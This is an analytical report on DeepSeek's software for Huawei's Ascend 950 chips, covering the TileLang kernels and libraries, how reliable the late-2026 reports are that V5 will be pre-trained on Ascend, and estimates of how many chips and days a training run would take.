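Huawei promised the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI reports that it was in mass production by then. The 950DT and the Atlas 950 SuperPoD were due in the fourth quarter. Huawei had not changed that schedule when it first showed the SuperPoD outside China in March, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026).

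Some systems arrived slightly early. Huawei said at its annual conference in mid-September that Ascend 950 SuperPoDs had entered commercial use. Its cloud division planned to rent out a 1,024-chip system in China from 30 September and in other countries from 30 November. TechNode does not specify which variant of the chip the system uses.

ServerNews reports that Huawei and China Telecom's Shanghai branch started a liquid-cooled 950DT cluster in September, with room for 1,024 chips. In the same article, it describes a cluster that opened in the southern city of Shantou in mid-November as the first built on the 950DT. These claims could both be true if Shantou is the first such cluster for foreign customers, as the headline suggests. The 950DT was therefore in use by mid-November at the latest, and probably by September.

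None of these accounts describes a working SuperPoD with more than 1,024 chips. The Shantou project cost 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million. At Epoch AI's assumed price, that would buy at most 7,500 950DT chips, with nothing left for buildings, cooling or networks. The project therefore cannot contain a full SuperPoD of 8,192 chips unless Huawei charged much less.

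## The software DeepSeek wrote for Ascend, September to December 2026

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek published tools and libraries for programming the Ascend 950, and on 1 December it added code for running its V4.1-Flash model on the chip. Weak software had been one of the complaints about Ascend in 2025, when DeepSeek reportedly failed to train R2. The two releases largely address that complaint for inference but only partly for training.

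### Why CUDA code does not run on Ascend

Nvidia's compiler translates a CUDA kernel into instructions that only Nvidia's chips can execute. Translating the same kernel for Ascend would not be enough to make it fast, because a kernel's speed depends on how well it fits the layout of the chip. Each processor in an Nvidia GPU contains matrix circuits and general-purpose cores that share its fast memory. An Ascend core typically combines one matrix unit with two vector units, according to *ENEC* (2026), a paper on compressing models for these chips. The matrix unit has several small buffers, and the program has to move every block of numbers through them in the right order.

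If a kernel multiplies two matrices and then normalises the result, the same group of threads can do both on an Nvidia chip. On Ascend, the result has to move from the matrix unit to a vector unit, which must wait for a signal that its input is ready. A programmer who moves the kernel to Ascend therefore has to reorganise it. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* estimates that a bad kernel can leave a chip at 20% of its theoretical speed, while a good one reaches more than 95%. Experienced engineers often spend weeks on a single kernel.

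Chipmakers offer libraries of ready-made kernels, but these lag behind new model designs, and users can't change their internals. DeepSeek changes its attention method with almost every model generation, so it needs to write its own kernels.

### A matrix multiplication in TileLang

TileLang is a language for writing kernels in Python. A team at Peking University developed it on top of TVM, an open-source compiler framework, and DeepSeek then brought it into production. DeepSeek said on 30 September that most of the kernels used to train its V4 models are now written in TileLang, in an announcement quoted in 龙's *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*.

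In TileLang, the programmer divides a calculation into rectangular blocks, called tiles, and chooses where on the chip to keep them. The compiler then handles most of the data copying and synchronization. 雷峰网 reports that a matrix multiplication takes just over 30 lines in TileLang, compared with 500 or more in CUDA.

Take two FP8 matrices, A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns. If the programmer divides the result, C, into tiles of 128 by 128 numbers, there are 1,024 tiles to compute. The central part of the program looks roughly like this:

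```python
for k in T.Pipelined(64, num_stages=3):
    T.copy(A[i * 128, k * 64], A_tile)
    T.copy(B[k * 64, j * 128], B_tile)
    T.gemm(A_tile, B_tile, C_tile)
T.copy(C_tile, C[i * 128, j * 128])
```

The numbers *i* and *j* give the position of the tile in C. Each pass through the loop copies a strip of A and a strip of B onto the chip, multiplies them and adds the result to `C_tile`. After 64 passes the tile is complete, and the last line writes it to memory. The setting `num_stages=3` lets the chip fetch the strips for later passes while it multiplies the current ones.

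The compiler turns this text into a tree of operations, plans memory use and generates code for the chosen chip. *TileLang* (2025), the paper that introduced the language, lists CUDA among the possible outputs. The new Ascend version instead generates Ascend C, Huawei's C++-based language for kernels. One part of the output runs on the CPU and launches the kernel, and the other runs on the accelerator. Huawei's compiler, part of CANN, then translates the Ascend C into the chip's instructions.

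On the chip, the first copy instruction brings the strips from main memory into a buffer called L1. Further instructions load pieces of A into the buffer L0A and pieces of B into L0B. The matrix unit multiplies the two and adds the products to the running totals in L0C. The Ascend 950 also has MXFP8 versions of the load and multiply instructions, which handle the scale factors along with the numbers.

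Tile size has a large effect on speed. In FP8, a square tile with *s* numbers on each side needs 2*s* bytes of input for every 2*s*² operations, or *s* operations per byte. The 950DT must perform 250 operations for each byte it reads from main memory to stay fully busy, but a 128 by 128 tile allows only 128. The kernel can still run at full speed if cores working on neighbouring tiles find about half of their data in their shared cache. A programmer can try another tile size in TileLang by changing a few numbers, whereas doing so in a handwritten kernel may also mean reorganising the buffers and synchronisation.

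Outside the kernels, the training program calls the same Python functions on every chip, so engineers do not have to rewrite it for each one. But TileLang has a separate code generator for each kind of chip, and a kernel tuned for Nvidia may still need different tiles or a different order of operations on Ascend. DeepSeek's own library of TileLang kernels has a separate implementation for Ascend. 雷峰网's claim that one set of code can run on every chip is therefore too strong.

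### The libraries of 30 September

DeepSeek released five libraries together with the Ascend version of TileLang. It said they correspond one to one with its libraries for Nvidia chips and came close to the hardware's limits in several key tests.

DeepSeek also says in the announcement that every TileLang kernel it uses in training has a high-performance counterpart on Ascend. If so, it has already ported much of the backward pass, which training V5 on Ascend would require. The claim does not cover kernels written in CUDA or other languages, and outsiders can test only the kernels that DeepSeek has published.

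#### DeepGEMM

DeepGEMM multiplies matrices, in both training and inference. If *X* is the input to a layer, *W* its weights and *G* the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, a training step needs three multiplications:

$$Y = XW, \qquad G_X = GW^{\mathsf T}, \qquad G_W = X^{\mathsf T}G$$

The first is part of the forward pass and is the only one that inference needs. The second passes the gradient back to the previous layer, and a forward kernel can often handle it because it has the same form. The third computes the gradient of the weights by adding up contributions from all the tokens in a batch, so it usually needs its own kernel.

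The Nvidia version has included weight-gradient kernels for both ordinary layers and experts since May 2025. Its documentation, DeepSeek's *DeepGEMM*, gives a top speed of 1.55 PFLOPS on the H800, about 78% of the chip's FP8 peak. For Ascend, the announcement mentions only general matrix multiplication and gives no speed. The one-to-one correspondence suggests that the Ascend version also includes weight gradients, but it may apply only to the libraries as a whole, not to every function in them.

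#### FlashMLA

FlashMLA computes attention, the part of a layer in which each token draws on earlier ones. It has one kernel for processing a prompt and another for generating the answer. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek×昇腾950适配再提升* (2026) gives these speeds for sparse attention on the Ascend 950:

| | 30 September | Late November | Share of hardware limit in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing a prompt | 0.410 PFLOPS | 0.425 PFLOPS | 98.5% |
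| Generating an answer | 0.360 PFLOPS | 0.372 PFLOPS | 86.1% |

Generation is slower because the chip has to convert stored numbers from FP8 or FP4 to BF16 before multiplying them. The November update also added a kernel that combines attention with the normalisation, position encoding and format conversion around it, so the chip doesn't have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back.

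The percentages imply a hardware limit of about 0.43 PFLOPS. Half of the 1 PFLOPS that Huawei announced for FP8 would be 0.5, so the chip DeepSeek tested seems to be somewhat slower than promised. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* also gives a lower FP8 figure for the 950DT, 0.804 PFLOPS, which it attributes to the manufacturer. If DeepSeek's chips run at that speed, a training run would need about 24% more of them than it would at 1 PFLOPS.

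The largest visible gap for training is in FlashMLA. DeepSeek's earlier documentation, *FlashMLA*, lists sparse-attention kernels only for processing prompts and generating text. 东方财富网's description of the November version adds a backward kernel, which training requires, but only for dense attention, in which a token draws on all earlier tokens. Nvidia contributed dense kernels of this kind for its Blackwell chips in August 2025. V4 uses sparse attention, so the dense kernels do not fill the gap.

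DeepSeek must have a backward kernel for sparse attention on Nvidia chips, because its V4 report describes how the kernel adds up gradients, but it has not included that kernel in FlashMLA. DeepSeek may also have an unpublished Ascend version. If it wrote the Nvidia kernel in TileLang, its claim about training kernels implies that the Ascend version exists.

#### TileKernels

TileKernels contains dozens of smaller kernels for the work between matrix multiplications. Some choose the experts for each token, some convert numbers to FP8 or FP4 and back, and others mix the four running sums in V4. Both training and inference need these operations.

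*TileKernels* (Wang, Xu, Cao et al., 2026), the library's documentation, is the clearest public evidence of DeepSeek's backward-pass code for Ascend. It lists forward and backward kernels for Engram, a table in which a model looks up short token sequences, as well as a kernel that sums the gradients of Engram's weights. It also states that the same Python functions now run on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. But Engram accounts for little of a model's arithmetic, and the documentation does not mention a backward pass for the other groups of kernels.

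DeepSeek writes there that it has used all the kernels in its own training and inference. That training could have taken place on Nvidia chips, so the statement does not show that DeepSeek has trained on Ascend. The Ascend kernels require a 950 chip and a recent version of CANN, so teams with older 910C clusters cannot use them.

#### DeepSelect

DeepSelect picks items from a large set of data. DeepSeek describes it only in general terms, and 钛媒体 thinks it is for choosing experts. TileKernels already does that, so DeepSelect more likely picks the entries that V4's sparse attention uses.

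The selection runs in the forward pass in both training and inference. It has no backward pass of its own, because gradients flow only through the selected entries. A kernel that works for inference should therefore also work for training, provided it selects the same entries each time.

#### DeepEP

DeepEP moves data between experts on different chips. Its dispatch operation sends each token to its experts before an expert layer, and its combine operation collects the results afterwards. Gradients take the same routes in reverse, so a training program can use each operation for the backward pass of the other.

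The documentation for the Nvidia version, *DeepEP*, describes one set of kernels that moves large amounts of data for training and processing prompts, and another that keeps delays short when generating answers. In a test with V3's pre-training settings on eight H800s in one server, dispatch ran at 153 gigabytes per second, out of a maximum of about 160. 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's software uses 90% to 95% of the communication bandwidth on Ascend. If that also holds in a large training cluster, it is a clear improvement on the slow links reported in 2025.

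A newer version of the documentation, also titled *DeepEP*, adds experimental functions for passing results between groups of layers and for dividing very long texts among chips. It lists no function for averaging gradients at the end of a step, which DeepSeek needs other software to do.

### What Huawei contributed

Huawei opened the Ascend C programming interface and the chip's underlying instructions to support the work on TileLang, according to Eastmoney's copy of the November report on V5. Compiler writers need this access because they can use a fast instruction only if they know that it exists and how it behaves.

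Huawei also supplied engineers. In the September announcement, DeepSeek thanked them for their unreserved support. *TileKernels* also credits Huawei with technical help throughout development of its Ascend version. DeepSeek wrote the libraries and decided what they had to do, since it knows which operations its models need.

Shan and Patel think each company gets something from this exchange that it could not supply itself. Huawei has chips but, in their view, no leading AI laboratory to prove them, while DeepSeek has demanding models but cannot buy enough computing power. The exchange resembles the feedback loop that Epoch AI credits for CUDA's lead. In 2025, Huawei's engineers helped with an existing chip, but this time the two companies also planned part of the system together.

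That system links 128 Ascend 950s in a network design Huawei calls UBL128. It suits inference well but is small for pre-training. Each 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory, so 128 of them have 18.4 terabytes, slightly less than the roughly 19 terabytes that V4-Pro's weights, gradients and optimiser values would need. DeepSeek would have to split a model of that size across several such systems or use Huawei's larger SuperPoDs.

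### DeepInfer and V4.1-Flash

DeepInfer, the program DeepSeek uses to serve its models, calls the kernels in the right order, manages memory and decides which requests the chips process together. According to Chu, the version released on 1 December 2026 supports V4.1-Flash on the Ascend 950 and on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It provides offline inference, in which a program submits requests directly instead of receiving them from a public service. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepSeek chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

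TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has released the code it runs in production. But 钛媒体 notes that the public FlashMLA lacks a piece of hand-tuned low-level code, which makes generation kernels 5% to 10% slower and the whole service up to 5% slower than in production. DeepSeek evidently still writes some code below the level of TileLang when speed matters enough.

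DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling large-scale user traffic for V4.1-Flash, but it did not say what share. It published live figures for 950DTs and for an unnamed competing chip, which 中华网's *华为昇腾概念股14股涨停 开源代码推动市场反应* (2026) reports is widely thought to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200:

| V4.1-Flash | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
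| Output speed per request | 138 tokens per second | 239 tokens per second |
| Revenue per chip per hour, off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan |

Faisal reports that DeepSeek recorded the Ascend figures over two hours on 1 December. The figures depend heavily on caching. In DeepSeek's data, the average prompt was 98,440 tokens, but 97.2% of those were already cached from earlier requests, so the chips had to process only about 2,760 new ones. The prompt speed DeepSeek gives, 929,600 tokens per second per chip, includes the cached tokens. Without them, the speed is 26,030 tokens per second per chip.

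The 950DT falls further behind the B200 as more users share each chip. According to values 钛媒体 read from DeepSeek's published charts, the 950DT generated 93% as many tokens per second as the B200 with eight users per chip, 47% with 64, and 36% with 256. At low load neither chip is near its limit, so good software can make the 950DT nearly as fast, but at high load the B200's faster memory and arithmetic matter more.

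The results for processing prompts are more relevant to training, because training also puts many tokens through each matrix together. The 950DT processed prompts at about 37% of the B200's speed, although 钛媒体 puts its FP8 peak at only 18% of the B200's. By that figure, DeepSeek's software used about twice as large a share of the 950DT's peak as of the B200's. This is encouraging for V5, but processing a prompt involves no backward pass, and DeepSeek may have tuned its B200 code less carefully.

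The charts also show that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips, which makes the American claims about smuggled Blackwells somewhat more plausible. But DeepSeek could have rented the chips outside China, and an inference test does not show which chips DeepSeek used for training.

#### The rise in share prices

By 2 p.m. on 2 December, the day after the release, shares in 14 of 71 Chinese companies linked to Ascend had risen by the maximum the exchange allows in a day, according to 中华网. That maximum is 10% or 20%, depending on the market.

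DeepSeek's code can explain only part of these gains. Chu reports that two of the companies, Changshan Beiming and Talkweb, rose by the daily limit for the fifth trading day in a row, so their rise had begun before the release. 创意信息, an IT services company that has lost money for five years in a row, gained 20% within two minutes of the opening, but the exchange also lifted a risk warning on its shares that day. It had imposed the warning because the company inflated its revenue in 2022. The companies mostly sell services or equipment for Ascend systems, and Huawei itself has no listed shares, so the share prices are weak evidence of whether the chips can train V5.

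### What a pre-training run still needs

DeepSeek has not published a complete training system for Ascend. Besides a backward kernel for sparse attention, such a system would need software to average gradients across thousands of chips. On Nvidia hardware, a library called NCCL usually does this, and Huawei's counterpart is HCCL. 雷峰网 warns that the two differ in interfaces, speed and fault handling, and that a small mistake in moving from one to the other can ruin a training run without stopping it.

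The Muon optimiser needs porting as well, including DeepSeek's scheme for dividing its large matrices among chips. Another program has to coordinate the whole run by dividing the model among the chips, saving checkpoints, replacing failed machines and finding chips that return wrong numbers. None of the September libraries does this, and neither does DeepInfer, which manages requests from users.

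DeepSeek has never published its full training system for Nvidia chips either, so gaps in what it has published for Ascend do not show that the software is missing. DeepSeek could also borrow from Huawei's openPangu-2.0 code and China Telecom's methods for recovering from faults, but it would have to adapt them to its own attention layers, optimiser and FP8 arithmetic.

DeepSeek also has not published results from a training run on the 950. Kernels that pass individual tests can still cause problems in a long training run or, as China Telecom found, in a larger model. For V3, DeepSeek compared the losses of smaller models trained in FP8 and BF16. A similar comparison between models trained on Nvidia chips and on the Ascend 950 would be much better evidence that V5 can be trained on Ascend than the speed of any single kernel.

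## November 2026: the report that V5 will be pre-trained on Ascend

Nearly five weeks after DeepSeek published its libraries for the Ascend 950, two Chinese news reports described a plan to train V5 on Huawei's chips. Later coverage often combines them, although each makes claims that the other lacks. STAR Market Daily, citing several people in the supply chain, reported that the plan covers pre-training. Caiwen identified the chip as the Ascend 950 and mentioned the year 2027.

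### The two items of 3 November

Only the opening of the STAR Market Daily article, which the financial news service Cailianshe distributed, was new. In Eastmoney's copy, the opening states that DeepSeek plans to pre-train V5 on Ascend chips, which it had until then used mainly for inference. The rest is background already public, such as the 2025 deployment in Gui'an, the launch of V4 and the post-training in Shenzhen. The article does not give the chip version, the number of chips or a date, and it quotes neither company.

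Caiwen's item is even shorter. 金融界's two-sentence copy, *DeepSeekV5被曝计划采用华为昇腾950训练，项目指向2027年落地* (2026), reports that DeepSeek plans to use the Ascend 950 as the core hardware for training V5 and that the project's schedule points to 2027. It cites no source beyond Caiwen. According to a notice below the text, AI generated it from third-party data, so the wording may not be exactly Caiwen's.

Caiwen probably published first. 金融界 posted a copy of Caiwen's article at 11:37 Beijing time, and Eastmoney posted a copy of STAR Market Daily's at 14:27. The originals could have appeared earlier, so STAR Market Daily could have published hours before Eastmoney copied it. But the news portal Phoenix relayed the STAR Market Daily article at 15:09 (凤凰网, *消息称DeepSeek V5计划采用华为昇腾芯片进行预训练*, 2026), which suggests that it was still new in the early afternoon.

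The two items differ on Ascend's earlier role. According to 金融界's copy of Caiwen's item, Ascend was used only for inference in the previous generation, not for training. STAR Market Daily's wording, that Ascend was used "mainly" for inference, is safer because Huawei said in April that its chips had done part of V4-Flash's training. If Huawei was right, Caiwen's item is wrong on this point.

According to the same item, V5 would be the first DeepSeek model trained natively on the Ascend 950. This is a limited milestone, because the chip came too late for V4's pre-training.

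### How later reports merged them

The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, drew on both versions that evening. In Eastmoney's copy of its article, The Paper says its reporter confirmed the plan to pre-train V5 on Ascend, but doesn't say who confirmed it. One sentence matches the STAR Market Daily article almost word for word, and another matches Caiwen's item. The claim also appears in the middle of an article about an unrelated DeepSeek product update, which is an unusual place for a newspaper to put its own scoop. The Paper's article therefore adds little independent support.

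The next day, TechNode cited STAR Market Daily but wrote "train" where the Chinese article has "pre-train". "Train" could also mean post-training, which the Shenzhen team had already done with V4-Pro on Ascend, though TechNode's reference to a new model suggests pre-training.

In the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, Li used Caiwen's version but made it more definite, writing that the partnership could extend to "full model training in 2027". The Chinese word for what happens in 2027 is *luodi* (落地), literally "to land". Business news uses it loosely for putting a plan into practice or delivering a project, so it need not refer to the training itself.

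Radar Digital's *DeepSeek V5 could be trained with Huawei Ascend 950 in 2027* (2026) reports that DeepSeek could pre-train V5 on the Ascend 950 in 2027, but notes that the plan lacks official confirmation.

| Beijing time | Outlet | Chip | Stage | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Nov, 11:37 | Caiwen, copied by 金融界 | Ascend 950 | training | 2027 |
| 3 Nov, 14:27 | STAR Market Daily, copied by Eastmoney | Ascend | pre-training | – |
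| 3 Nov, 21:09 | The Paper, copied by Eastmoney | Ascend 950 | pre-training | – |
| 4 Nov, 09:26 | DIGITIMES (Li) | Ascend 950 | "full model training" | 2027 |
| 4 Nov, 15:58 | TechNode | Ascend | training | – |
| 4 Nov | Radar Digital | Ascend 950 | pre-training | 2027 |

The Ascend 950 and the 2027 date come only from Caiwen, although readers of the merged versions could easily attribute them to STAR Market Daily's supply-chain sources. The Ascend 950 is still the likely chip, because DeepSeek's new libraries require it and older Ascend chips lack FP8 circuits, but there is no comparable evidence for 2027.

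### What the wording leaves open

"Pre-train on Ascend" could refer to only part of pre-training. DeepSeek could do most of the V5 run on Nvidia chips, then continue from a checkpoint on Ascend. V5 may also come in two sizes, as V4 did. Pre-training only the smaller model on Ascend would be much easier, and news outlets could still report that DeepSeek had pre-trained V5 on Huawei's chips.

Neither item rules out continued use of Nvidia chips. Caiwen's reference to "core" hardware suggests that other chips will also contribute. DeepSeek could keep Nvidia chips for smaller trial models, data tests or post-training. But trials on Nvidia chips would not reveal faults specific to Ascend, which might then appear only in the full run.

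The size of the cluster is also unknown. In September, Bloomberg reported a plan to supply DeepSeek with at least 160,000 Ascend 950s for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. A lower figure, 16,000, comes from a leaked transcript of a meeting on 20 May between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors, which 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) published in July. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript and an AI edited it. DeepSeek has not confirmed it, and 虎嗅网 warns that the transcript's numbers may be wrong. Both figures could be right, since the lower figure is for chips for adapting software in May and the higher one is for a later plan, but it is unknown how many of the chips would be used to train V5.

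The year 2027 could refer to the start of pre-training, its end or the model's release. A release in early 2027 would require pre-training to begin around the end of 2026, only a few months after the first Ascend 950DT clusters went into service. If pre-training starts in late 2027, the model might not appear until 2028. DeepSeek released the V4 preview 16 months after V3, and the same gap would put V5 in August 2027, but one interval is a poor basis for a forecast, especially when the company is changing hardware.

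### What is known of V5

DeepSeek has published no specifications for V5, but the name appears in the public code of DeepSeek Harness, the company's software for running models as agents. TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026) lists three versions of the name: `deepseek-v5`, `deepseek-v5-open` and `deepseek-v5-next`. All three are in a test file that contains no benchmark results or release schedule.

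The file tests how Harness handles unrecognized models. When a user logs in, Harness requests a list of models from DeepSeek's server, and each entry can specify the oldest version of Harness that works with it. According to 凤凰网's *DSH测试文件“泄密”，DeepSeek V5就要来了？* (2026), `deepseek-v5` specifies no version, so Harness hides it as unsupported. The entry `deepseek-v5-open` works with any version from 0.0.1 onward and appears in the list at once. The third entry requires version 99, while the public versions of Harness are still at 0.2, so it always triggers a request to update. "Open" here means open to all users and does not indicate whether DeepSeek will publish the weights.

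The test does not establish that V5 is already in training or on DeepSeek's schedule. The article concludes that it must be, because nobody would write such a test for a model that was not on the roadmap. But the test needs names that the current software does not recognise, and the next number in the series is an obvious choice. The impossible version number shows that the programmer was making up values. A developer had uploaded the code on 24 September, more than a month before the press noticed it.

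The discovery still set off speculation about an early release. The Chinese site Mydrivers guessed mid-November in an article carried by 凤凰网, *下一波果然是大的，DeepSeek V5大模型已现身官方代码库* (2026), but DeepSeek did not release V5 that month.

Mydrivers makes a better point about how DeepSeek names its models. V4.1-Flash kept the number 4 despite its new architecture, an improved version in October got no new number, and R2 never appeared under that name. DeepSeek might therefore give the name V5 to a model it pre-trained on Nvidia chips and call the Ascend model something else, in which case the November report would be wrong only about the name.

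#### Rumours about its size

In September, The Information reported that DeepSeek was training a model with about 2 trillion parameters and that Liang had told investors the next step was 8 trillion, according to DoNews' *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大* (2026). DoNews does not connect either model with V5. If the smaller model is V5, DeepSeek was already training it six weeks before STAR Market Daily described the pre-training as a plan. The two reports fit together more easily if the 2-trillion model is another V4 model and V5 is the 8-trillion one, but this is a guess.

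Eight trillion parameters would be five times V4-Pro's total. That size would no longer be unusual. DoNews reports that ByteDance is pre-training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, and that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion, of which 104 billion are active. No figure has emerged for V5's active parameter count, which affects the cost of training more than the total does.

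If the transcript in 虎嗅网 is accurate, Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek would publish the weights of even its strongest future models. Publishing V5's weights would let outsiders test its quality themselves.

### Whether V5 would be a first

STAR Market Daily ends by asking whether a top Chinese model can complete its pre-training on domestic hardware, and says the question had so far drawn doubts but no answers. The article's only example of training on Chinese chips is the post-training in Shenzhen. It omits Huawei's Pangu models and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which their developers say had already been pre-trained on Chinese chips.

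LongCat-2.0 arguably doesn't count as a top model. Kimi K3, released a month later, scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond in Moonshot's tests, nearly five points more than LongCat-2.0 scored in Meituan's. But V5 would have to meet the same standard. If DeepSeek completes the run and V5 trails the best Chinese models of 2027, DeepSeek will have repeated Meituan's result.

### How reliable the report is

People in the supply chain, such as makers of servers, cables and cooling equipment, see the orders and delivery dates for a large cluster, and often the site. An order for 950DTs with a fast network would suggest training, but the chips also suit inference, and a supplier would not normally see which programs DeepSeek runs on them. The sources therefore probably know more about the purchase of Ascend chips than about their use for pre-training, unless someone at DeepSeek or Huawei told them.

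Suppliers also gain from such a story. Pre-training V5 on Ascend would mean large orders, and expecting those orders can lift suppliers' share prices, as happened with Ascend-linked shares a month later. STAR Market Daily does not name the companies, so readers cannot tell how much each had at stake.

Huawei and DeepSeek both have reasons to welcome the report, though there is no evidence that either company planted the story. Shan and Patel think Huawei's chips need proof from a leading laboratory, which DeepSeek would provide. According to DoNews, DeepSeek was raising about 50 billion yuan in September and had hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. It planned to spend part of the new capital on computing infrastructure, and a supply of chips that Washington cannot cut off would appeal to investors.

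Other evidence makes the plan plausible. DeepSeek says it has Ascend counterparts for all the TileLang kernels it uses in training, and it would hardly need all of those for inference alone. In the May transcript, Liang predicts that within a year people will stop thinking of the software for Chinese chips as poor, and says production capacity is the main remaining bottleneck. Shan and Patel expected DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027. But all of this was public before 3 November, so a well-informed supplier could have worked out the plan without inside knowledge.

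Even a true report of a plan is a weak guide to the outcome, as DeepSeek's reported failure to train R2 on Ascend shows.

Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei had publicly confirmed or denied the report by early December 2026. DeepSeek discussed the Ascend 950 in detail on 1 December, but only for inference. Its silence about V5's training chips is weak evidence, because it has not named the chips it used to pre-train V4 either, and that model is already released. Huawei would have a strong commercial reason to announce a successful run, so if V5 comes out and Huawei does not say it was pre-trained on Ascend, DeepSeek probably used other chips.

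## How many Ascend chips a V5 training run would need

The November reports on V5 do not include a chip count. The most detailed figures for how many chips DeepSeek had and thought it would need come from the leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors on 20 May 2026. According to the transcript, Huawei was giving DeepSeek about 16,000 Ascend 950s, which Liang considered enough to train a model of V4's generation but not the next one. A simple calculation is broadly consistent with his view, although the length of a run can vary more than fourfold depending on how well the chips work together.

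### What Liang told investors

The transcript is machine-made, DeepSeek has not confirmed it, and 虎嗅网 published it without checking it against a recording. But *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institution that invested in DeepSeek told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that the contents were genuine. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham also cite a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek had paused a follow-on funding round and that the leak frustrated Liang. The main statements are therefore probably Liang's, but any single number could be a transcription error.

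Liang put DeepSeek's fleet at about 20,000 "H-equivalents", most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. "H" presumably stands for Nvidia's Hopper generation. He expected many more machines in the following months, "basically all Nvidia" (基本上都是英伟达). If an H-equivalent is an H100, the fleet's peak FP8 performance was about 40,000 PFLOPS, and 16,000 Ascend 950s would have raised it by 40%.

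The Chinese wording suggests that the 16,000 chips were an allocation and not yet a working cluster. In one passage Liang says Huawei "is giving" DeepSeek the chips, and in another he describes them as a share of Huawei's production capacity. He does not say whether they are 950PRs or 950DTs. He equates them with 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (Blackwell) chips and says DeepSeek bought them to help Huawei improve its software ecosystem.

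The transcript also gives a much larger figure, 200,000 Ascend 950s, but for a much larger model. Liang estimated that the biggest models in the world have about 800 billion active parameters, and that training one would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s, not counting research. In the passage that 李 and 温 quote, he compares the model with one "as large as AI" (跟AI同样大), probably because the software mistranscribed the name of a company or model. The meaning is still clear because he later repeats the figure of 200,000 for a model with 800 billion active parameters.

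Liang mentioned a smaller next step for DeepSeek itself, with models of 150 billion and then perhaps 250 billion active parameters. He hoped to start training the first at the end of 2026 or in 2027. He said DeepSeek could not count on Huawei's chips for its larger models in 2026 but might be able to use them in 2027 or 2028. This timing fits the reported plan, but he did not call any of these models V5, and V5's size remains unknown.

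V5's size may itself depend on the supply of chips. In 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, an edited version of the same remarks, Liang says DeepSeek works out how large a model it can train with the resources it has.

Liang told investors that DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips but with TileLang instead of Nvidia's software. That does not match the original V3, for which DeepSeek wrote code in Nvidia's PTX, so he may have meant a later model. If he meant V4, he was saying that DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia chips.

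### The length of a run

By the six-operation rule, the computation in a training run is

$$C = 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Its length is then

$$t = \frac{C}{n \times P \times \text{MFU} \times u}$$

where *n* is the number of chips, *P* the peak speed of each and *u* the share of the time in which the run makes progress. The rest of the time goes on failures, restarts and repeated work. The results are only approximate, because the six-operation rule leaves out some arithmetic.

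Under the assumptions below, 16,000 Ascend 950DT chips would take about 88 days to train a model with 104 billion active parameters, as many as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has, on 35 trillion tokens, about as many as Meituan used for LongCat-2.0. The run needs 6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion, or 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip has its announced FP8 peak of 1 PFLOPS, the MFU is 30%, as Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE, and 60% of the time is productive, then each chip delivers 0.18 PFLOPS on average. Together, the chips deliver 2.88 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and would finish the run in 7.6 million seconds.

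The same assumptions give these times for other models:

| Active parameters, tokens | FLOP | 16,000 chips | 50,000 chips | 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, 32 trillion (V4-Flash) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 10 days | 3 days | under 1 day |
| 49 billion, 33 trillion (V4-Pro) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 39 days | 12 days | 3 days |
| 104 billion, 35 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 88 days | 28 days | 7 days |
| 150 billion, 35 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 127 days | 41 days | 10 days |
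| 250 billion, 35 trillion | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 211 days | 68 days | 17 days |
| 800 billion, 35 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 675 days | 216 days | 54 days |

These times agree fairly well with Liang's remarks. With 16,000 chips, DeepSeek could repeat the pre-training of V4-Pro in less than six weeks, but a model with 150 billion active parameters would take more than four months. His 200,000 chips would train the 800-billion model in under two months. A cluster of that size is therefore reasonable for finishing such a run quickly, but far larger than a model of 150 or 250 billion would need. Training time grows in proportion to the amount of data, so 70 trillion tokens would double the times in the last four rows.

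The shortest times in the table are unrealistic. V4-Pro's largest batch was 94.4 million tokens per step, or about 5,900 tokens per chip on 16,000 chips but only about 470 on 200,000. The larger cluster would also have to finish each step, including the exchange of gradients, in under a second to complete some 350,000 steps in three days. Communication would take up much more of each step, and the MFU would fall well below 30%.

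### Tech Buzz China's estimate of 49 days

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that training a model of K3's size would take 49 days on 50,000 950DTs, compared with 28 days in the table. They assume slightly more computation (2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP), but most of the difference comes from chip speed. Their estimate implies that each chip averages about 0.11 PFLOPS, while the table assumes 0.18.

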